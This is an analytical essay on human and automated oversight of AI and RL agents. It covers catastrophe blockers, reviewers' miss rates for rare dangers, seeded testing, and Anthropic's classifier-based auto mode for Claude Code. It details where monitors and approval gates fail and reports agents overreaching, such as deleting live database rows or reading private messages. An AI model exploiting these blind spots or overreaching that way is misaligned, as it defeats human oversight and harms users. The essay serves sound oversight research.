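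Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had foreseen much of this in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which laid the groundwork for the Atari experiment. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans worked on both. The paper describes a program that sits between an agent and its environment and lets a person block actions without knowing how the agent works. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the program can store each blocked action in a table, and the person can stop watching once the agent has tried every catastrophic action once. Otherwise, a classifier has to replace the table.

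Abel and colleagues also prove that blocking can work even when the person's knowledge is quite rough. Suppose someone can estimate the long-run value of every action to within $\beta$, and the program blocks any action whose estimated value is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate. The program then never blocks the truly best action, and every action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. In one of their examples, the agent loses 200 points for falling into lava and earns one for reaching the goal, so estimates that are wrong by almost 50 points would still keep it out of the lava.

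This supports the idea that a reviewer can recognise a catastrophe without being able to predict performance. But the guarantee holds only if the estimates are that accurate for every action in every situation. It fails if, for example, the reviewer doesn't know that a certain square contains lava, because the estimate there is then wrong by about 200 points.

In Abel and colleagues' own test, a program took the place of the person and enforced a speed limit on the paddle in a simple game of catching objects. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was only penalized for speeding performed nearly as well as one whose speeding the program blocked, but the penalized agent's total score over the whole period was about five times worse. The researchers warned that real people might have to watch for a very long time, that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, and that a heavy car needs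 to brake well before it reaches an obstacle.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem of braking in *Look Before You Leap*. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate up to ten steps ahead before each action. Several Blockers estimate how likely the simulated path is to end in a catastrophe. If the estimate is too high, a planner looks for a safer action.

Two of Xu and colleagues' five simulated tasks differ only in how quickly a sliding puck can stop. The puck can stop in one step in the first task but needs 13 steps from full speed in the second. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method that judged only the next action worked in the first task but failed in the second and in the other three, which involved a robot arm and a four-legged walker. Xu and colleagues' method caused almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than the methods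 it was compared with in the harder tasks, but the designer must still know roughly how far ahead to look. Xu and colleagues also reduced forgetting by storing dangerous experiences separately and replaying them as often as safe ones, so forgetting may be easier to solve than it seemed in 2017.

The human labelling took about three hours for the pucks and the arm and five for the walker, or between 100,000 and 180,000 labels at roughly 0.1 seconds each. Xu and colleagues kept the total down by hiding the penalties for catastrophes from the agent during this phase, so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles, and by sometimes starting it right next to one. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a laboratory it would mean running a search that has not learned to avoid explosions, with a person as the only protection.

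### Predicting when people will step in on the web

Software agents that use websites give people more varied reasons to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each worked through 20 tasks with such an agent. People spent an average of 24 seconds out of 117 acting themselves on ten standard tasks, and 14 out of 86 on tasks they chose. They stepped in when the agent made mistakes or got stuck, when it ignored a preference such as a price limit, and sometimes to prevent an error they could not have undone.

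Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. Their best model correctly classified 85.3% of the test steps, the same share as a model that never predicts an intervention. Judging by its other published scores, it predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, so it would have missed 78% of the interventions as a substitute for the user's judgement.

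The model was meant to make the agent more pleasant to use, and it may be good enough for that. In a small study, people rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher than the earlier version. But the model's performance suggests that a Blocker would need more examples for websites than for Pong, because people's reasons for intervening on a website are much harder to learn than the position of a paddle. The training data contained between 150 and 190 steps at which a person intervened, whereas 120 dangerous examples were enough for a perfect record in Pong.

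### Robots that learn under supervision

Real robots now learn some tasks quickly enough for a person to watch all of their training. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt. An operator watched and took over with a hand-held controller whenever the robot got stuck or was heading for a state it could not recover from. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task. After an hour and a half of training on the memory card task, the robot succeeded every time.

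Here the robot could finish learning without the operator first training a Blocker, so the labour formula matters much less. However, most of the protection against damage came from a separate controller, which limited the robot's movements so that even random actions would be safe. Live corrections were impractical for one task, in which the robot had to whip a block out of a wooden tower, so Luo and colleagues used 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

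Later work has reduced training time further. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average training time of 63 minutes across five tasks, compared with 80.7 minutes for Luo and colleagues' method. Preparation also takes time. In *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 demonstrations took 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable.

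Human corrections do not always improve on the robot's action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress, and the action they chose was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures measure skill at the task, and people may well be better at seeing that a robot is about to hit something. Still, a program that copied such corrections exactly would often make things worse.

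Several groups have tried to replace the human operator. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, object to the "human bottleneck" because constant vigilance is tiring and expensive. Their system, AutoSERL, guides the robot back whenever it strays more than two centimetres from a path that a person has demonstrated once. In some of the experiments, it permanently switches off this guidance once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten corrections. That rule makes sense for faster learning, but the results from Pong suggest it would be a poor way to prevent catastrophes.

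The robot can also decide when to call for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that does this and performs about as well as one that a person monitors continuously. But Saunders and colleagues' condition implies that good average performance is not enough if a single missed call could be catastrophic.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot's progress stalls and steer it back towards states that had previously led to success. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues observe that most human effort in this kind of training is spent on robots that are stuck rather than robots doing something dangerous. They still want people to handle failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike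 anything in the model's memory.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed most of the remaining human intervention in a successor, *UniIntervene++*, which let a program choose continually between the robot's own policy and two kinds of automatic help. People controlled 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% under Luo and colleagues' method on the same tasks, and training took between 29 and 131 minutes. The robots did not learn on their own, because automatic help was active for more than half of the steps.

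Automation had removed most of the routine corrections, and the few remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the robot was entering unsafe states. In the longest task, moving a ring, the operator was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds out of 131 minutes. That figure excludes time spent watching, and an operator who has to stop an unsafe movement must already be paying attention when it begins.

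## Experiments on people who look for rare dangers

A person who supervises a robot or approves a search's candidates spends most of the time looking at things that are fine. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists in mind. Their experiments use pictures rather than programs or chemical recipes, so the exact figures may not carry over to an approval gate. But they measure how often people miss a rare danger, which had to be assumed in the calculations and theorems.

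### Attention over a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps, and they had to respond whenever it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count Mackworth's 1948 work as the first major laboratory research on the problem.

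This decline is much less steep than that of Turan's simulated reviewer, who lost 80 percentage points in 40 reviews. Mackworth's task is also more like watching an Atari game than approving candidates, because its signal disappeared after a moment. At an approval gate, the candidate waits until the reviewer decides, but experiments with rare targets show that people miss many dangers even when they can look for as long as they like.

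### More misses when dangers are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people with no special training to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of packed luggage. In some sessions half of the images contained a tool, and in others only one or two in a hundred did. Wolfe explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that amateurs could do 2,000 searches with rare targets, which no radiologist would have time for. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). False alarms became less common.

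Some dangers are much rarer than 1%. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied such targets with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated baggage. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the data covered more than 20 million searched bags. Of the 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The gap is very large, although some of the rare items may simply have been harder to recognise, and missing a gun in a game harms nobody.

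Mitroff attributes this to players adjusting separately to the frequency of each kind of item. He points out that up to one mammogram in 100 shows a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Likewise, each way for a candidate to be dangerous would be rarer than danger as a whole. In the earlier example, one candidate in 100,000 is dangerous, which is already 150 times rarer than the cut-off for the game's rarest items.

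Professionals have the same problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing they were in an experiment.

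| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Experiment, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their ordinary work. In the later session, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But as Evans and colleagues argue, the radiologists had more reason to try hard in their ordinary work, when they thought they were looking at real patients, and they still missed more cancers there.

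These results mean that the miss rate in the earlier calculations depends partly on the base rate. Reviewers still miss fewer dangers in total when dangers are rare. Among 1,000 mammograms, the radiologists would miss about 60 cancers if half the women had cancer and about three if 1% did. But an operator who measures reviewers on a test with many dangerous candidates will underestimate how often they miss rare ones. With ten dangerous candidates and independent misses, a reviewer who misses 12% has a 28% chance of stopping them all, while one who misses 30% has a 3% chance.

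### Seeing less or doubting more

People may miss rare dangers because they see them less well, or because they become readier to decide that nothing is wrong. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each candidate is and refuses those above some threshold. Let $H$ be the share of dangerous candidates that the reviewer stops and $F$ the false-alarm rate, and let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

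$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous candidates from harmless ones. The criterion $c$ measures where the reviewer sets the threshold for raising an alarm, and a higher value means more reluctance.

For the radiologists, $c$ was −0.28 when cancer was common and 0.16 when it was rare, so they became more reluctant to report it. Their $d'$ also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37. This is weak evidence that they became worse at telling which cases had cancer, because it rests on only 100 cases and pooling the responses of 14 people with different thresholds tends to lower $d'$.

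Larger collections of data suggest that rarity mainly affects people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, possibly because researchers left weaker results unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%.

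A higher threshold is often sensible. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should refuse a candidate with description $x$ when

$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}>\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $p$ is the base rate and the two $C$s are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If both mistakes cost the same and one candidate in 100,000 is dangerous, a refusal makes sense only when the description is about 100,000 times likelier for a dangerous candidate than for a harmless one. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and is usually right to doubt it. At an approval gate, however, a miss may well cost 100,000 times as much as a false alarm, which would cancel out the effect of rarity. A reviewer who follows the everyday habit will then approve far too much.

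Feedback seems to strengthen the habit of answering that nothing is there. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem for workplaces where people seldom learn at once how they did. An automated search is probably closer to the laboratory, because an approved candidate soon runs and the reviewer almost always learns that it did no harm. Hiding the results might help, but reviewers could then no longer learn from near misses. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people drift the other way and start to count milder cases as examples of the rare thing.

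The threshold may not explain every miss. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to wandering attention, though the rare targets appeared in 10% of searches. In other experiments, people got so used to answering "nothing there" that they answered too quickly, but they could catch their mistakes when given a chance to correct their last answer. An approval gate could give reviewers that chance by holding each approved candidate for a minute before running it.

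Even a perfectly set threshold can't make up for poor sensitivity. With their better $d'$ of 1.79, the radiologists would have to flag about 70% of healthy women to miss only 1% of cancers, and about 90% to miss only 0.1%. To miss one danger in a thousand while refusing only 1% of harmless candidates, a reviewer would need a $d'$ of about 5.4, three times as high. Most of the test cancers were fairly subtle. An obviously explosive mixture may be easy enough to recognise for a reviewer to reach that $d'$, but a mixture like the one in the cooled reactor is not.

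### Making dangers seem more common

If people miss rare dangers because they expect to find nothing, showing them more dangers should help. Most other remedies have been disappointing, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that failed. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove the effect of rarity, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Filming them made them more accurate overall but did not remove the effect.

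Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven methods in 2007, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. The successful method interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also increased false alarms.

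Newly trained airport screeners also benefited in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth. The screeners were better at finding threats in that set, and they stayed better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice could explain part of the lasting improvement, since they had already searched four sets by then.

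Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. Half the students had a burst of 50 extra displays in the middle, with a T in half of them. The others had 50 extra displays scattered throughout, all with a T. After each extra display, the researchers told the students whether it had contained a T and, if it had, circled the letter. Both methods improved detection on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, without adding false alarms, but students still missed many Ts. In a later experiment with a harder version of the task, scattered extra displays raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%.

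The most important result for an approval gate comes from an experiment in which students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In the harder version, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain the result.

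A reviewer who regularly saw known examples of overheated reactions might therefore get better at spotting overheating without getting better at spotting the accumulated ingredient in the cooled reactor. The operator of a search for novel candidates may not know which dangers to show reviewers. Rewards also have a limited effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but that rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

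The method could also require many dangerous examples. For them to make up 10% of the total, an operator would have to add about 111,000 to a stream of a million candidates, or about 1,100 if a filter had already cut the stream to 10,000. Adding examples in short bursts would require fewer, but nobody has established how long the effect of these bursts would last over months of work.

### What a second reader adds

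A second reader helps most when the first reader missed a target by chance. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so someone who missed one might well find it on another look. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again.

The hospital experiment fits this pattern. A second radiologist would probably have caught the seven missed cancers that all six readers found later. The other eight were less certain to be caught, because at least one of the six readers missed each of them again. If the candidates with the best-hidden dangers are also hard cases, a second reader will help least with them, even though they need one most.

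Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading, where two people check each case, reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. An operator who can use only one of these measures therefore has no clear reason to choose inserted cases to improve detection, though they also serve as a test.

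### A successful trial of triage

The best evidence that triage can work comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

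Radiologists did 44% less reading in the group with software, where screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. False alarms did not rise significantly, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was useful. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had also found more cancers with software, 6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1, but the result was less conclusive, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

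The cancers that screening missed matter more for an approval gate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
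| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with software (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The upper limit was within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. Triage saved nearly half the work and probably missed no more cancers than before, and it may have missed fewer.

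In this trial, though, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so it couldn't release a case that nobody had looked at, which would have been dangerous. In the retrospective study comparing versions of the software, the version from the trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening but only 45% of interval cancers. If programmes had released every mammogram with a lower score, they would have missed at least 13% of the cancers that radiologists find.

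Keeping one reader for every case also limits the savings to half. For a million candidates at a minute each, the Swedish method would reduce the work from 33,300 hours for two reviewers to about 18,700, which is still more than one reviewer would need without software.

The trial can't separate the benefit of triage from the benefit of help with finding suspicious areas. Triage may have helped partly by making cancer less rare among the mammograms that two radiologists read. The 44% reduction in readings implies that about 12% of mammograms were in this group. If the scores sorted cancers as well as they did in the retrospective study, about one in 20 of those mammograms showed a cancer, so radiologists had good reason to take them seriously.

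Breast screening is better suited to triage than a search for novel candidates is. Developers can train software on large archives of mammograms from women whose later health is known. Breast cancer also looks much the same from one year to the next, whereas a search changes what it proposes depending on what reviewers and filters approve.

Doctors also diagnose many of the missed cancers between screenings, which Swedish women have every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers could therefore compare the number of these interval cancers in the two groups, about 175 in total. An operator can't test a filter this way if each miss is a catastrophe. Dangerous candidates are also too rare. About 420 women in the software group had a cancer that either screening or a later diagnosis revealed. At a base rate of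 one in 100,000, a search would have to propose 42 million candidates to include 420 dangerous ones.

A search that varies a familiar reaction comes closer to meeting these conditions, especially if the laboratory has records of thousands of similar runs and its typical accident is a ruined batch. The operator could then test triage on ruined batches, though a filter that catches those might still miss an explosion.

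### Testing reviewers with known dangers

An operator who can't wait for misses to be discovered can use seeded testing, which mixes known dangers in with the real cases. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require airports to use for this purpose. It adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots the image, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

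In 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, which seems to come from these tests. The investigators were testing whole checkpoints and hid some objects on their bodies, so the figure doesn't measure how well people read X-rays. But a monthly score on inserted images would not have shown how easily someone trying to get past a checkpoint could do it. An automated search that keeps whatever reviewers approve can similarly find what gets past them, even if no one is trying to deceive them.

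The number of test cases that an operator needs follows from a short calculation. If a reviewer's true miss rate is $m$ and misses are independent, the chance of catching all $n$ inserted dangers is $(1-m)^n$. A perfect score rules out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-m)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

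A perfect score on 30 cases therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10%, and a perfect score on 300 cases shows only that it is probably below 1%. The earlier figure of 3,000 cases for 0.1% follows from the same formula. If the reviewer misses one case, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the operator needs about 4,700 cases to show that the miss rate is probably below 0.1%.

A reviewer has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. Even someone who misses one danger in 10,000 has only a 74% chance of catching all 3,000.

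Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases to check quality. At their pace of 50 cancers in nine months, inserting 3,000 would take 45 years. An automated search could go faster. At a minute each, adding 3,000 test cases to a million candidates would take reviewers only 50 more hours. Inventing 3,000 dangerous candidates that reviewers can't recognise as tests would be the hard part. Evans and colleagues had to give every inserted mammogram a fictitious name, number and medical history.

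The tests also affect the miss rate they measure. With 3,000 test cases and ten real dangers, reviewers would see dangers about 300 times as often as they would without the tests, and would probably miss a smaller share of them. The measured miss rate would then apply only while the operator kept inserting test cases as often. Permanent testing is therefore better than an occasional audit, because it measures the miss rate and probably also lowers it.

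The variety of test cases matters as much as their number. If an operator makes 3,000 cases by changing small details in ten basic designs, and a reviewer who recognises one version of a design recognises them all, the test amounts to ten cases. A perfect score would then show only that the miss rate is probably below 26%. Reviewers who get feedback on the tests may also become very good at spotting those ten designs without getting better at spotting anything else. The bound of $3/n$ applies only to dangers that resemble the test cases, and a search for novelty is likely to produce other kinds.

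Operators can watch for trouble between tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long each decision takes. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers escalate or override a request, and what share of inserted errors they catch.

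Only the last of these directly measures what reviewers miss. Very quick decisions are a bad sign, but slow ones are not proof of care, since people still missed rare targets when they were forced to slow down. A low refusal rate is even harder to interpret. If one candidate in 100,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer and one who has stopped reading will both refuse almost nothing.

Another test proposed in the framework uses an operator's own records. Experts re-examine past requests with as much time and help as they need, and the operator compares their conclusions with what reviewers decided under the normal workload. This avoids the need to invent realistic dangers, and it would show how many misses are due to haste. It can't reveal dangers that the experts would also miss, and when dangerous candidates are very rare, the experts may have to re-examine a very large number of requests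 to find even one.

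## Approval of coding agents' commands

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, which makes the user the reviewer. Most commands are routine, but a wrong one can delete a database or publish a password. Companies that sell these agents can count the commands users approve, and in 2026 one of them also measured how many dangerous commands people stop.

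### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

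Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the breakdown was calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

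The classifier alone let through 116 commands, or 11%. If a tester had also examined every command and either could refuse it, 110 would have got through, or 10.4%, so adding a person would have made almost no difference. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands. They refused six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people.

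Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, and that rarity probably made it easier to miss.

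There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. The testers' own files were not at risk, and developers whose files were would probably look harder. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the study used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% is based on much less evidence than 1,053 different cases would provide. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands five times as often as the testers did, they would catch only 68%.

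People did better in an independent experiment with a different kind of agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven, or 32% excluding the one approved most often, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But more than a third of the actions were overreach, and some people may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

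Yan's second group reviewed only the actions that a language model escalated to them. The model let eight harmless actions through and escalated the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. People still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

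### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and it suspects that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything when few requests are dangerous.

The refusals are not good evidence of care either. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 3% of prompts refuse 30 for every dangerous one, so most of their refusals must have other reasons, such as a command that looks useless.

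Users reject far more of Claude Code's plans, 39%. This suggests that people read the plans, but not necessarily to check for danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, most rejections are about what they want built. A developer is well placed to judge that, but may not know whether a plan is dangerous. Only a test seeded with dangerous plans would show whether people catch them more often than they catch dangerous commands.

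Of the 203 developers in the survey, 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share was similar, 61%, among developers who carefully review the code an agent writes. Those who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they are a reason not to assume that high stakes make people careful.

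Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This selectivity could make a low average level of care less dangerous if people recognise which requests need close attention, but most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't.

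Many users also remove the approval step altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. At some time, 62% of users had switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

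These figures are more worrying for an approval gate than the 97%, because a tired reviewer still catches something, while nobody reviews a command that a rule has already approved. The miss-rate calculations assume that reviewers keep the gate in place, but users who can remove it often will. The operator of a dangerous search would therefore have to prevent reviewers from switching off their own approval prompts.

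### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

Auto mode is a form of triage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design of March 2026, which sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match the user's own rules, though auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
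2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model with more than twenty rules about what to block. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

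After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. When no user is present, it ends the session. So people see only the cases with repeated refusals, not every suspicious action.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

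| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick stage flags 850 and the reasoning stage releases 810 of them, which makes the system far less annoying. But the reasoning stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can't catch dangerous ones that the quick stage missed. It also releases about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the quick stage caught, which raises the overall miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

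A programmer probably wouldn't tolerate 850 interruptions, but the operator of a search might. Among a million candidates, a filter like the quick stage would flag about 85,000. At a minute each, people could review these in about 1,400 hours, less than one working year. To do better than the reasoning stage, they would have to miss fewer than 11% of the dangerous candidates flagged, and Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Even if reviewers missed none, the quick stage would still release 6.6% of the dangerous candidates. If a million candidates included ten dangerous ones on average, the chance of no catastrophe would then be only 52%. With both stages and no human reviewers, it would be 18%.

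### How far to trust these figures

The 17% miss rate probably comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might miss a larger share of those.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Nobody's consent makes a catastrophe acceptable, so a search's filter for catastrophes could ignore consent and would avoid this kind of mistake.

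Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how common such harm was across all sessions. If the systems had flagged auto mode sessions at three times the rate of manual ones, auto mode would have had slightly more harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a language model graded the harm.

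Even so, by November Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers). Its March article also says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such changes.

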